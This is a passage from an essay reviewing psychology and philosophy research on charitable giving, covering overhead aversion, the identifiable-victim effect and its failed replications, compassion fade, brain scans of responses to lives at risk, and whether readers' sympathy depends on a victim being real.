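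Karlan and Wood suggest that the larger donors cared more about impact, and that the analytical passage distracted smaller donors from the emotional message that usually prompts a gift. Niehaus's model fits the small donors fairly well, since evidence of a solid but ordinary benefit leaves less room to imagine a splendid one. It fits the large donors less well, because good news should not have made them give more if they had already been assuming the best. But the size of someone's past gifts is a rough guide to their motives, since it also reflects how much money they have.

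Reactions to overheads also show what donors care about. Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, repeated four studies by Baron and Szymanska with 1,403 Americans recruited online. In one question, charities A and B each prevent five children's deaths for every $1,000 they receive, but A spends $200 of it on advertising and B spends $100. Someone who cared only about the children would have no reason to prefer either charity, but participants allotted more to the one that spent less on such costs (d = 0.70, measured in standard deviations). They also favoured charities that had cost less to set up, although new donations would save the same number of lives at either charity.

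These preferences don't reduce the number of lives saved, because the charities do equal good. Some participants may also have doubted the stated figures and taken high overheads as a sign of bad management. The questions about dividing money between charities are more informative, because people gave some of it to a charity that needed $12,500 to save a life when the other needed only $10,000. Splitting $100,000 equally would save nine people instead of ten. In Baron and Szymanska's original study, participants distinguished the allocation they thought right from the one they thought most efficient, so they hadn't just misunderstood which charity did more good. Chan and Feldman also found that participants preferred to help children in their own country over equally needy children elsewhere (d = 0.52).

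Participants liked a charity better when another donor covered its overheads (d = 0.60). Chan and Feldman treat this as a preference that efficiency can't justify, but it could be sensible under their wording. Half of a $100 gift to charity A reaches children, while all of a $100 gift to charity B does, and the other donor pays a further $100 for B's administration. If that donor would not otherwise have given the money, choosing B helps more children. Gneezy, Keenan and Gneezy (2014), in *Avoiding overhead aversion in charity*, had earlier found that telling people someone else had covered the overheads led more of them to give and raised donations. Another team later replicated the result.

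Andreoni's three terms don't quite capture the dislike of overheads. A $20 gift is $20 whether it pays for grain or for stamps, and in the advertising question the children do equally well. Perhaps donors want their own money to feed the child. The dislike would then be a kind of warm glow that depends on how donors picture their gift being used. However, all of Chan and Feldman's participants were dividing imaginary money, and people may be more willing to indulge such preferences when the money isn't real.

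### A hypothesis about the origins of sympathy

Andreoni and Niehaus assume that givers already care how a stranger is doing. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes proposes how the brain might produce that caring. Byrnes works on AI safety and hopes that understanding human social instincts will help with it, but his hypothesis is about people.

Byrnes treats the brain as a system that learns from reward signals, which can be pleasant or unpleasant. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem send these signals when, for example, we eat while hungry or feel pain. He supposes that one such circuit sends a pleasant signal when someone we like or admire seems happy, and an unpleasant one when they seem to be suffering. He calls this "Sympathy Reward". It makes relieving a friend's pain feel like a relief to us too.

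To explain concern for people who aren't in front of us, Byrnes uses the example of a spider. Evolution can build a circuit that detects a big spider in view, but not one that directly detects a spider hiding behind the sofa. The brain has to work out that the hidden spider resembles the visible one. Suppose this resemblance affected only what the brain had learned from past rewards, and not the reward signal itself. The thought of a hidden spider would be unpleasant at first, by association. But no unpleasant signal would follow, so the brain would soon learn that hidden spiders are fine, and anyone who saw a spider could feel better by closing their eyes.

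Byrnes concludes that the brain must generalize before it computes the reward. A predictor learns which thoughts and situations resemble those the innate circuit detects, and can then trigger the circuit itself. The thought of a hidden spider produces a real unpleasant signal every time, so the fear persists. He thinks a predictor can likewise activate the brain's marker for "thinking of another person" when a friend is far away. If he is right, a letter about a friend's illness can keep hurting, and we still want to help her while she is away.

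He lists five ways in which the response can fail:

1. We aren't thinking about the person at all.
2. We are thinking about them, but not as a person. We might notice only a deformity, for instance, or see them as a kind of machine.
3. We see them as an enemy, in which case their suffering may even please us.
4. They seem unimportant to us, which weakens the response without stopping it.
5. They seem to be doing well when they aren't.

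A report can cause any of these. A newspaper can leave out a famine, reduce fifty households to a line in a table, or print an old photograph of Samira smiling. A false report can also produce sympathy for someone who doesn't exist, because the circuit responds to how someone seems to be doing. Byrnes mentions concern for the suffering of teddy bears as an example of sympathy that goes too far.

Because another person's suffering is unpleasant to think about, Sympathy Reward also gives us a reason to stop thinking about it. Instead of helping, we can look away, or persuade ourselves that the sufferer is fine or deserves it. Niehaus's giver avoids news about what his gift achieved, while someone with Byrnes's circuit might avoid the appeal itself. A written appeal is much easier to avoid than a crying friend. Byrnes thinks people keep paying attention partly because they like to imagine others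 admiring their compassion, and partly because anxiety holds their attention whether they like it or not.

It is unclear how strongly the circuit responds to distant strangers. When a commenter raised the finding that compassion doesn't grow with the number of victims, Byrnes replied that he thinks of that effect in terms of reading about an earthquake across the world. He wrote that such news has some connection to the original reward signals but is "several steps removed", whereas a performer with stage fright can look real people in the eye. He later described much of that reply as early brainstorming and said he had little confidence in it. He also doubts that psychological experiments could do much to test his account, because he expects he could easily explain any result.

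## Experiments on giving to one person and to many

Byrnes's commenter raised the finding that compassion doesn't grow with the number of victims. It comes from experiments that compare how much people give after reading about one person in need with how much they give after reading about many. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) ran four of the best-known ones around a university in Pennsylvania and reported them in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid people five one-dollar bills to fill in a survey about technology, then gave each person an envelope and a letter asking for money for Save the Children. People could privately put as many of the dollars as they liked into the envelope.

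### A named girl and a page of statistics

Some letters had a photograph of a girl and introduced her as Rokia, a seven-year-old from Mali who was desperately poor and might starve. Others gave figures on hunger in Africa, such as three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi and eleven million people in Ethiopia who needed food at once. In the first study, the 121 participants gave an average of $2.83 after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading the figures.

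Half the participants in that study had first read a short lesson about this tendency. It gave the example of Baby Jessica, a child who fell into a well in Texas and received more than $700,000 from the public. People who had read the lesson gave $1.36 for Rokia and $1.26 in response to the figures. The lesson narrowed the gap only by reducing gifts to Rokia.

Perhaps participants took the lesson as a hint that people give too much to children like her. In the second study, all 99 participants read a lesson. Half read that people react more strongly to specific victims, and half read that people react less strongly to statistics. The wording made no detectable difference, and the average gift in each of the four groups was between $1.00 and $1.43.

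The third study left out the lesson and had 159 participants read about Rokia, the figures, or both. They gave an average of $2.38 for Rokia alone, $1.14 for the figures alone and $1.43 for Rokia with the figures. Adding true information about how many other people were hungry cut the average gift by 40%. One possible reason is that $2 seems too small to matter when eleven million people are hungry.

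To rule out that explanation, the fourth study kept the letters the same and changed people's frame of mind before they read them. The 165 participants either solved arithmetic problems, such as how far an object travels in 360 seconds, or wrote down what they felt on hearing words like "baby". Those who read about Rokia gave $2.34 after the questions about feelings and $1.19 after the arithmetic. Those who read the statistics gave about $1.50 after either task. The arithmetic was unlikely to make the famine seem larger, so Small and colleagues concluded that calculation weakens sympathy for one child and that prompting people to feel does not increase sympathy for millions.

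Their questionnaire only partly supports this. In the first study, people who had read about Rokia did not report being significantly more upset, touched or sympathetic than people who had read the figures. Feelings correlated more strongly with gifts among those who had read about Rokia without the lesson (0.55, against 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups). Reading about Rokia may have made people more willing to act on their sympathy without making them feel much more of it.

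The two letters differed in more than the number of victims. Rokia's letter had a photograph and said that a gift would change her life for the better, whereas the page of figures described only the need. A donor who cared about results therefore had some reason to prefer Rokia's letter. It also said that any money would go to Rokia, although all the donations went to Save the Children.

Small and colleagues say that money would ideally go wherever it does the most good, but that a charity may still help more people by showing a single child if it would otherwise raise less. They also doubt that careful thought always reduces generosity. They cite a study in which participants decided how much help to offer people with AIDS, some of whom seemed to be to blame for their infection. When a second task distracted them, both liberals and conservatives gave less help to those they blamed. Without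 the distraction, liberals gave equal help whether or not the person seemed to be to blame.

### One family, one child or eight

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, had already tried to separate identification from the other information a name and photograph convey. In one experiment, some participants lost their money, and each of the others could share theirs with one of the losers, known to them only by a number. They gave more if that number had already been chosen than if it was about to be. The researchers then asked the public for donations to Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses for needy families. People gave more when they read that the family they would be helping "has been selected" than when they read that it "will be selected", although neither group learned anything about the family.

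These donors were in much the same position as someone holding Suikkanen's sealed envelope. A particular family existed and the charity knew its name, so the donors could think about that family by way of the charity. But they had no details to be right or wrong about, so the additional money could not have been a response to the family's situation. (It might have been a response to something duller, since a project that has chosen its family sounds closer to laying bricks.)

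Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, tested whether identifying victims increases donations to a group as well as to one person. A little over a hundred students at the Hebrew University read about either one sick child or eight, whose lives depended on an expensive new drug. Only some of the students saw each child's name, age and picture. Identifying the single child made contributions much larger, but identifying all eight children made little difference. Kogut and Ritov concluded that the effect is largely confined to single victims.

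Their second paper that year, *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*, used real money and added a choice. People who saw only one appeal gave more for a single identified child than for a group, but when people had to choose between the child and the group, they preferred the group. When comparing the two, they could evidently see that more children mattered more. Outside experiments, though, people usually see one appeal at a time.

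In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll and colleagues found that giving could begin to decline with the second child. Their participants gave most when they read about Rokia alone, and less when a boy called Moussa appeared beside her. Two children are easy to picture, so if this result is right, the difficulty of imagining millions can't be the only reason that concern fails to grow with the number of people in need.

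Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) studied a different pattern, in which people respond to the share of lives saved instead of the number. Participants valued a programme that would save 4,500 people in a refugee camp more when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. The number of lives saved was the same, but it was 41% of the smaller camp and less than 2% of the larger one. Small and colleagues point out that this could explain part of why people gave more to Rokia. Helping her solves the whole problem described in the letter about her, while helping one of eleven million Ethiopians solves almost none of the larger problem.

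### Larger studies and pooled results

Most of these experiments divided 100 to 200 participants among several groups. Later researchers repeated them with many more people, or pooled the results, and often found little or no effect.

Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 results on identified victims from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. Gifts in Small and colleagues' first study had a standard deviation of about $2, so a correlation of 0.05 would mean that people gave about 20 cents more to Rokia than in response to statistics. The actual difference was $1.66. The three largest experiments in Lee and Feeley's set found almost no effect, including one with 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004.

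Even 20 cents may be an overestimate, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which tends to make the average of published results too high. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data with methods that try to correct for this. They estimated the correlation at 0.002, or less than a cent on the same scale, and found that the data were about 15 times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one.

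Maier and colleagues also ran a new version of Small and colleagues' experiment. FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research, lists it as a failed replication in its atlas. Participants gave about the same amount whether they read about an identified victim or statistics. Which one they read explained 0.0% of the variation in gifts, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 0.3%.

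Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated Kogut and Ritov's experiment with the sick children. They recruited 2,003 Americans online and analysed the answers of 1,835. Participants imagined that they had just earned $5 and said how much of it they would give towards a drug costing $500,000. Neither the number of children (one or eight) nor whether they had names and faces reliably changed the amount given, and the two factors didn't interact as they had in the original Jerusalem experiment. Participants' distress and sympathy didn't follow the original pattern either.

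The researchers also added versions in which the identified children were American or Russian. Participants offered less for the Russian children than for the American ones (d = 0.24) and less than for children they knew nothing about (d = 0.19). Identifying someone can therefore reduce concern if the details mark that person as foreign. Readers who know only that a child is ill may imagine a child who lives nearby.

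Lesner and Rasmussen sent fundraising letters to more than 25,000 people who had previously given to a charity. Some letters were about one identifiable victim, and others were about statistical victims. The letters about one victim didn't bring in significantly larger donations. Because the recipients were deciding at home what to do with their own money, the result is more informative about actual appeals than a survey of students would be.

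The evidence on how people respond to lives saved as a share of lives at risk is also less settled than it used to be. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues ran replications and extensions of two studies by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, and their title poses the direction of the effect as a question. Majumder and colleagues cite this work in urging caution about the original result.

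However, Butts, Lunt and colleagues (2019), in *Helping one or helping many?*, pooled 95 samples with 13,259 people and found that both the intention to help and actual helping fell as the number of victims rose. In a preregistered experiment (one whose design and analysis the researchers fixed in advance), Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025), in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, compared several ways of asking for donations to a programme that gives people cash. One recipient's testimony raised more than a Singer-style argument, the results of an evaluation, or exercises in taking someone else's perspective.

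### How the results can differ

Some of these findings only seem to conflict, because the studies asked different questions. Lee and Feeley asked whether people help more when a victim is identified, while Butts and colleagues asked whether people help less when there are more victims. A donor could treat named and unnamed children alike and still give less to eight than to one. A testimony like the one Vieira and colleagues used also supplies a story, and perhaps some evidence that the programme works, so its success doesn't show that a name and a face would have the same effect on their own. Calling all of this "the identifiable victim effect" makes the findings look like inconsistent results about a single phenomenon.

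The difference between real and imaginary money may also matter. Small and colleagues' participants gave up real dollar bills that they could have kept. Majumder and colleagues' participants lost nothing by being generous, and offered on average about $3 of an imaginary $5. In one condition, 36% offered the whole $5, so they couldn't have offered more for a child who moved them more. Kogut and Ritov let their students name any amount. But in the experiment that Majumder and colleagues repeated, the students' money was also imaginary, while Lesner and Rasmussen's donors spent real money and still showed no preference.

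The participants also differed, and Americans answering paid online surveys may read an appeal less attentively than students whom an experimenter approaches in person. Majumder and colleagues changed the children's names from Israeli to American ones and blurred the pictures slightly. They accept that any of these differences could have weakened the effect. But if the effect appears only with certain photographs or among Israeli students, we can't learn much from it about how people in general respond to strangers.

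Selective publication is harder to dismiss. Butts and colleagues' 95 samples averaged about 140 people each, and the largest experiment in Lee and Feeley's review had almost as many participants as all 95 combined. Large differences can easily arise by chance in small studies, and if the studies that find them are the most likely to be published, even a careful average will be too high. A correction like the one Maier and colleagues made might shrink the decline with group size as well.

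The evidence that naming a victim generally increases gifts is therefore weak, and the large gap between gifts for Rokia and gifts prompted by statistics is a poor guide to how much naming a victim would help an ordinary appeal. Scope insensitivity is better supported, because it also appeared in the failed replications. Majumder and colleagues note that giving the same for one child as for eight is odd in itself. The drug costs $500,000 in either case, so people offered about $3 whether saving a life cost $500,000 or $62,500.

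Vieira and colleagues found something similar with numbers that described results instead of victims. Participants gave about the same whether they read figures showing that the cash programme was highly effective or figures showing that it barely helped. The researchers concluded that readers weren't processing the figures as numerical information, although showing people a page of results had raised more money than making no appeal. Perhaps numbers reassure donors that somebody has checked. If so, a donor can be grateful for the evidence and still ignore its content, and the gift then fails the accuracy condition.

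### Attention, self-protection and the drop in the bucket

Psychologists have two main explanations for why feeling might sometimes fade as numbers rise. The first is that emotions respond more readily to individuals than to groups. We see one person as a coherent whole, with a face and a mind, and attend closely to that person. A group is vaguer, so it holds our attention less well and never stirs much feeling to begin with. Slovic adds that quick, intuitive feeling is too crude to register the difference between large numbers.

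Cameron and Payne's *Escaping Affect* (2011) proposed instead that people could feel a great deal for a group but stop themselves because they expect the feeling to be overwhelming or expensive. In a preliminary study, students thought it would cost more to help eight children from Darfur than to help one. Cameron and Payne also reviewed 22 studies in which compassion had failed to grow or had shrunk, and found that 15 had asked for a donation. They suspected that the request caused the result.

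In one experiment, 120 students read about either one child or eight. All expected to report how they felt, and half also expected to say how much they would donate. Among students who didn't expect the donation question, those who read about eight children reported more compassion than those who read about one. Among students who did expect it, those who read about one child reported more, though the difference was small enough to be chance. Expecting the question made little difference to compassion for one child but clearly reduced it for eight.

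In a second experiment, 60 students moved a slider for a minute to show how upset they were while looking at one, four or eight children. They also filled in a questionnaire on how well they control their emotions. Those who controlled them well became less upset the more children they saw, while those who controlled them poorly showed no reliable difference. The first group's responses diverged only after about half a minute. Their feelings for the eight children didn't rise and then fall, so they had apparently kept the feelings from developing.

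In the third experiment, Cameron and Payne told some students to adopt a detached attitude and others to let themselves feel whatever came. The detached students were more upset about one child than about eight, while the others showed no reliable difference. However, the instruction to be detached didn't by itself significantly reduce feeling for the eight children, which is the change most important to the theory. The experiments were also small, and several of the key results only just reached the usual threshold for significance. Given the record of other findings in this field, the experiments need to be repeated with many more people.

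If Cameron and Payne are right, compassion fade is a kind of choice. Someone who looks at eight children and feels little has noticed them enough to guard against feeling more. This would fit Byrnes's account of why people look away from suffering. If the attention account is right, that person barely takes the children in. The difference would matter to a charity, because a better picture might help an inattentive reader but would only give a defensive reader more to avoid.

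In Butts and colleagues' pooled data, larger numbers of victims did not significantly reduce empathetic concern, which should decline under both explanations. Larger numbers did reduce how good people expected to feel about helping, which is close to Andreoni's warm glow. They also reduced how much difference people thought their help would make, which is the familiar drop-in-the-bucket effect.

Donors who believe their gift achieves less when more people are in need are usually mistaken. A $20 gift buys the same amount of grain whether fifty households are hungry or fifty thousand. In the experiment with the sick children, the same gift does eight times as much good when there are eight of them. Donors seem to confuse the amount of good a gift does with the share of the problem it removes, which falls as more people need help. A donor who makes this mistake might care a great deal about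 the people in the report but be wrong about the effect of helping them. Somebody could correct that belief more easily than they could change what the donor feels.

### Brain responses to 200 headlines

Questionnaires depend on people knowing and admitting what they feel. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, therefore used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow and oxygen as a rough measure of brain activity. At the University of Sussex in 2019, they scanned people reading 200 short headlines based on real events, and analysed the scans of 25 participants, nearly all British. Each headline stated how many people were at risk, in which country, and from what threat, such as a flood or a disease. The number ranged from one to tens of thousands, and the country was either the United Kingdom or one of 56 others.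 Two seconds later, the word "ALIVE" or "DEAD" appeared below the headline.

For comparison, participants also saw 100 messages about credits they might lose, each an entry in a lottery for £50. Activity in visual areas and part of the frontal cortex increased with the number of credits at stake. No region became more active as the number of British lives at risk rose, and many became less active, including one near the right temple that researchers associate with thinking about other people's minds.

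The pattern for lives abroad was more complicated. Activity in many of the same regions was low for one person, higher for groups of two to 500, and low again for more than 500. Earlier studies had proposed such a curve, but the researchers tested for it only after looking at their data. One part of the visual cortex also responded more as the number of lives abroad rose. The university's own account, *University of Sussex neuroscientists reveal limits of human compassion for global crises* (Harris, 2026), simplifies the results for other countries by reporting that activity broadly decreases as numbers rise, wherever the people are.

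The researchers then compared responses to the words "DEAD" and "ALIVE" in three regions that earlier studies had linked to seeing other people in pain. These regions responded more to deaths than to survival when the people were British, but showed no measurable difference when they were foreign. The contrast between the British and foreign cases was statistically significant in all three regions, so the result doesn't rest only on the lack of a measurable difference for foreigners.

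A response that is the same whether people live or die clearly fails the accuracy condition. But this response was in three small regions of the brain, and the participants had read the word on the screen and knew what had happened. In those regions, the difference between death and survival also grew with the number of victims, which is hard to reconcile with a general numbness to large numbers. When participants rated the headlines afterwards, those about more people tended to make them feel worse.

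Their decisions about money followed yet another pattern. Participants imagined being a government minister with up to £100,000 for each of twelve projects to prevent deaths from flooding. They allotted an average of £36,035 to projects in the UK and £31,237 to projects abroad. They allotted £13,175 to save one person in the UK, £2,972 per person to save five (about £14,900 in all), and £7.04 per person to save 10,812 (about £76,000 in all). They spent more to save more people, but nowhere near in proportion.

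The £100,000 limit explains much of the last figure, since nobody could have spent more than £9.25 each on 10,812 people. The limit doesn't explain the small difference between one person and five, where only two or three of the 25 participants spent the maximum. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler acknowledge that falling brain activity and rising budgets don't match, and suggest that other kinds of reasoning may partly make up for the weaker response.

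The researchers also urge caution about the behavioural results until larger studies repeat them. Their participants were mostly left-leaning and had mostly opposed Brexit, so the bias towards home might be stronger in other groups, and people may respond differently in a scanner from how they respond to the news. Harris reports their warning that scans show patterns of activity, not a single explanation for behaviour. When asked why they might respond more to events at home, participants cited the chance that such events would affect them or someone they knew more than they cited identifying with the victims, so some of the stronger response to British deaths could be fear.

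### Displays that combine numbers and people

Designers have tried to make large numbers more moving by drawing attention to the individual people counted. A chart might use one dot or figure for each victim, or a news site might place photographs of refugees beside a map of their route. Lee-Robbins and Adar (2026), in *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, note that studies of such charts have found very small effects on helping at best. They tested whether alternating between charts and individual stories works better.

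Researchers made three videos about hunger and displacement in Somalia, each about five and a half minutes long. One used photographs and stories of individual Somalis, one used charts and maps, and one was half and half. They showed each of 460 people online one of the videos, then let them donate any part of a real $2 bonus. People gave an average of $1.02 after the stories, $0.86 after the charts and $0.75 after the mixture.

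Only the difference between the stories and the mixture was statistically reliable, so the experiment suggests that mixing charts with stories can make them less effective, but doesn't show that stories work better than charts. Small and colleagues found the same in their third study, when they put statistics next to Rokia's story. In the mixed video, though, charts replaced half of the stories, and the film switched back and forth several times. Lee-Robbins and Adar suggest that viewers may have found it harder to follow. Viewers of the stories were slightly more upset than viewers of the charts (3.4 against 3.1 on a five-point scale), but no more sympathetic.

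Chauvergne, Hachet and colleagues (2026), in *From Statistics to Individuals*, tried to join statistics and information about individuals more smoothly. Their virtual-reality display starts with a bar chart of women killed in suspected femicides in France in 2022. As the viewer zooms in, the bars split into squares, one for each woman, and the squares turn into human figures. The viewer then stands among the life-size figures and can walk up to each woman's figure, read about her, and look around the neighbourhood where she died.

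Twelve people tried the display and were interviewed afterwards. Most found it upsetting, and several said that the figures made the deaths more real. One said that standing in the crowd had made her realize how many women there were, a reaction that compassion fade would seem to rule out. Others found it morbid or intrusive, and two felt helpless. The researchers recruited the participants through friends and colleagues, didn't compare the display with an ordinary chart or article, and didn't measure donations or any other help. The interviews show that a display can make people feel something for a large number of victims, but not that it makes them help more.

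Chauvergne and colleagues had chosen the figures from a limited stock of ready-made models, matching them to the women's photographs where they could. When one man learned this, he stopped looking at the figures. He said the women's real faces would have struck him much more.

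## Experiments on whether it matters that the person is real

The man who stopped looking at the virtual figures still knew that they stood for real women. But many readers of novels have cried over people who never existed. In *How Can We Be Moved by the Fate of Anna Karenina?* (1975), the philosophers Colin Radford and Michael Weston disagreed about whether it makes sense to cry over them.

### Tears for an invented sister and for Anna Karenina

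Radford imagines that you are having a drink with a man who tells you a harrowing story about his sister. Once you are upset, he says that he has no sister and made the story up. You can't go on feeling sorry for her. In another example, a friend writhes and moans, and you know that he is only acting. You can't pity him for pain he isn't in, but you may well be horrified if he tells you that he is re-enacting the death of a man he killed. Radford concludes that in ordinary life other people's suffering moves us only if we believe that it has happened or might well happen.

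Yet audiences weep when Mercutio dies in *Romeo and Juliet*. They know they are in a theatre, or they would try to stop the fight. Radford also rejects the suggestion that readers of *Anna Karenina* weep for all the women who have suffered as she did, because it is Anna they pity. He admits that sadness at a play is usually milder than other sadness, rarely outlasts the performance, and doesn't stop people eating chocolates. But he thinks it is still sadness, and that it is incoherent to feel it while knowing that nobody has died. He compares it to the little jump a tennis player makes to lift a ball that is heading into the net.

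Later philosophers restated the puzzle as three claims that can't all be true. Friend (2022), in *Emotion in Fiction*, gives a version close to this one:

1. We have emotions about fictional characters.
2. We don't believe that these characters exist.
3. We can have an emotion about something only if we believe that it exists.

Many philosophers read Kendall Walton as denying that emotions about fiction are genuine. In his example, Charles watches a terrible slime approach on a cinema screen. Charles has all the symptoms of fear, but he knows he is safe and stays in his seat. Walton thinks Charles is playing a game of make-believe, like a child who pretends there is a dungeon under the dining table, and that Charles is afraid within the game. According to Friend, Walton accepted that Charles feels a real emotion and denied only that it is the same kind as fear of a real danger. The Stanford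 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotional Responses to Fiction* reports the objection that people know when they are starting a game of make-believe, whereas a film simply frightens them.

Philosophers now more often deny that emotions require belief. Noël Carroll and others hold that a thought is enough, so merely thinking of a woman in Anna's situation can sadden us. Some go further and identify emotions with bodily feelings, which need no thought at all. Phobias support both views, since people can be terrified of a dog they know to be harmless. If either view is right, the puzzle rests on a mistaken theory of emotion. But then it is harder to explain why you stop being upset when the man confesses that he invented his sister. You can still think about her, so if the thought were enough, you should still be upset.

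Friend argues that Radford's complaint was about rationality, and that he never held that all emotions need a belief. Pity is normally a mistake if there is nobody to pity. Someone who said "I know your sister doesn't exist, but I still pity her" would sound confused, and Radford saw no reason to judge readers who pity Anna differently. Friend answers that readers keep their feelings about a character partly separate from the rest of their lives, and that how far they should do so depends on how realistic the story is. Readers of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* shouldn't go looking for its heroine, Sethe, but the novel is realistic about the horrors of slavery, so their pity for her can properly extend to people who really were enslaved, and could lead them to support reparations for those people's descendants.

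The composite Samira could have worked in the same way. If the writer had explained in the appeal that she was based on four children in the village, readers could have pitied her as a character and sent grain for the four. But the writer presented her as a real girl, so donors who learned the truth would be in the same position as the person who heard about the sister.

Weston thought Radford had overlooked that Mercutio belongs to a work of art. Nobody feels ashamed of having been too cowardly to save him. Weston also pointed out that a bare statement of what happened to someone can move us if it is fact, but not if it is fiction. One line in a newspaper about a drowned child may upset a reader, but "In chapter nine, a child drowns" will not. If he is right, being told that a report is fiction should matter most when the report is short and plain, and least when it is a well-told story.

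### The same story presented as true or invented

Psychologists can test this by giving people the same material and telling only some of them that it is true. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock did so in 2000 with a story about a girl who is stabbed at a shopping mall. Readers became equally absorbed in it whether they thought it was fact or fiction.

*When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact* (Hartung, Withers and colleagues, 2017) reports a much larger experiment, run online with mostly Dutch readers, whose average age was 51. Each person read one of four short stories by a Dutch writer, with an introduction calling it either fictional or based on true events. The researchers analysed 1,843 people's answers about how absorbed they had been, and slightly fewer people's answers about how much they liked the story and what they remembered. Overall, the description made no detectable difference to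 any of these, although third-person stories seemed sadder to readers who thought them true.

Earlier experiments had found differences. When Rolf Zwaan told people that a text came from a newspaper, they read it faster and remembered the events better than people who were told it came from a novel, but remembered the wording less well. Hartung and colleagues suspect that this had little to do with whether readers believed the text was true. People read newspapers for information and novels for pleasure, so naming the source also affects how they read. However, a story "based on true events" can still be largely invented, and some of Hartung's readers may have assumed that the writer had made up most of the details.

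In a study of sadness, Thalia Goldstein (2009) compared people's reactions to four sad items, two of which she presented as factual and two as fictional, with their reactions to a sad memory of their own. According to Futility Closet's *Safe Tears* (2019), participants reported about the same sadness in every case but much more anxiety when they remembered their own experience. Relkov (2013) infers that people may seek out sad stories because they can be sad without being anxious. A stranger's real misfortune also seems to have affected these participants more like a tragedy in the theatre than like a misfortune of their own, as Mandeville had suggested in 1723.

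Two other teams did find that the label mattered. Friend describes experiments by Sperduti and colleagues, who used silent five-second video clips, and by Sennwald and colleagues, who used five-minute clips with sound or one-page texts. In both, people reported less intense emotion about sad material when they thought it was fictional. Sperduti and colleagues found no physical difference between the groups, but Sennwald and colleagues found that skin conductance, which rises when people are aroused, responded less to material people thought was fictional. *Does believing something to be fiction allow a form of moral licencing* reports a further experiment, in which viewers of a film about the murderer Russell Williams were equally aroused whether they believed it was a real recording or an improvisation by actors.

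This evidence only partly supports Weston. Silent five-second clips leave almost no room for storytelling, so it makes sense that it would matter whether they were real. But the label also made a difference with Sennwald's longer clips and full pages of text. People in both experiments may also have reported weaker sadness because they thought they ought to, since it can seem heartless to report the same sorrow for a real victim as for an actor.

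*Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* reviews past research and concludes that apparently real suffering provokes stronger emotion and more physical arousal than fictional or hypothetical suffering. However, some of the studies it cites varied more than whether the suffering was presented as real. In one, brain activity associated with empathy for pain was weaker when people saw cartoons of injured hands than when they saw photographs. A cartoon is less detailed than a photograph, so the difference may have had nothing to do with whether the hands were real.

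### George Bush and Cinderella

Abraham and von Cramon (2009), in *Reality = Relevance?*, scanned the brains of 19 German speakers in their twenties as they read single sentences about someone who was thinking about or meeting another person. The other person was a friend or relative of the participant, a celebrity such as George Bush, or a fictional character such as Cinderella. Participants judged whether the event was possible. (It is possible to dream about Cinderella but not to have dinner with her.)

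Two brain areas, one at the front and one further back, responded most to friends and relatives, less to celebrities and least to fictional characters. Researchers associate both areas with personal memories and thoughts about oneself. Abraham had found the difference between Bush and Cinderella in an earlier study. She and von Cramon suggest that real people feel more real to us because we know more about them, and more kinds of things. We know Cinderella only from her story, but we may have opinions about Bush's policies and remember when we last saw him on television.

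The questions about fictional characters were also harder, and participants answered them more slowly and less accurately. That could explain some of the difference between Cinderella and Bush, but not the difference between Bush and a participant's mother, because the questions about those two were equally easy. If Abraham and von Cramon are right, whether someone exists matters only because it affects how much we know about them. A donor who has read one page about Samira may know far less about her than about Anna Karenina, so Samira might seem less real. But the scans did not measure sympathy or willingness to help.

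### Feeling and obligation

All of these experiments changed what people believed about a person's existence, because existence can affect a reader's feelings only through belief. Telling people openly that a story was fiction reduced their reported sadness in some experiments and made no difference in others, but it didn't eliminate the sadness in any of them. So people can feel sad when the existence condition isn't met, even after being told explicitly that nobody suffered. In Radford's example, the feeling ends because the listener discovers a lie, though even then it may take a while to fade, as fear does after a nightmare.

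Believing that a person is real probably matters more to what people do than to what they feel. *How Does Fiction Reading Influence Empathy?* argues that readers can sympathize freely with characters because they owe the characters nothing, while a sad newspaper report may make them feel obliged to help. This fits Cameron and Payne's finding that expecting to be asked for money can reduce compassion, since nobody asks readers to give money to a fictional character.

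If so, fiction might sometimes move people more than news does. In *Towards a Psychological Construct of Being Moved*, people recalled times when something sad had moved them and rated the intensity of the feeling on a three-point scale. Events in their own lives and events in fiction both averaged 2.9, while real events they knew about from the media averaged 2.5. However, people chose these memories themselves. Someone who has read two hundred novels can choose the saddest, and will have spent many hours with its characters, whereas a news item takes a minute or two.

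Believing that a victim is real can also make people less kind. In some experiments, observers watch an innocent person apparently receive electric shocks and then rate that person's character unfavourably. A common explanation is that they want to believe the world is fair, and it seems fairer if the victim deserved the shocks. *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* reports that observers who knew the shocks were only a role-play didn't rate the victim unfavourably. Byrnes described blaming the victim as one way people escape sympathy, and readers don't need to do this with a character in a novel.

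Fiction can still lead to real donations. *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* describes a British experiment with more than 800 people, some of whom read, heard or watched a fictional story about the climate. The video could increase donations, and it left people happier and better able to imagine alternatives to how society now treats the environment. Viewers were no more absorbed in it, though, than other participants were in what they read or heard. Since the characters couldn't receive money, any donations had to go to a real cause, much as Friend's reader of *Beloved* might support reparations. The experiment can't show whether the same story would have raised more if people had believed it was true.

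### Whether novels help readers understand people

Reading about fictional characters might teach people to understand real people who need help. David Comer Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported in 2013 that people who had just read a few pages of literary fiction did better on tests of understanding others than people who had read popular fiction, non-fiction or nothing. In one of the tests, participants looked at photographs of people's eyes and judged what each person was feeling.

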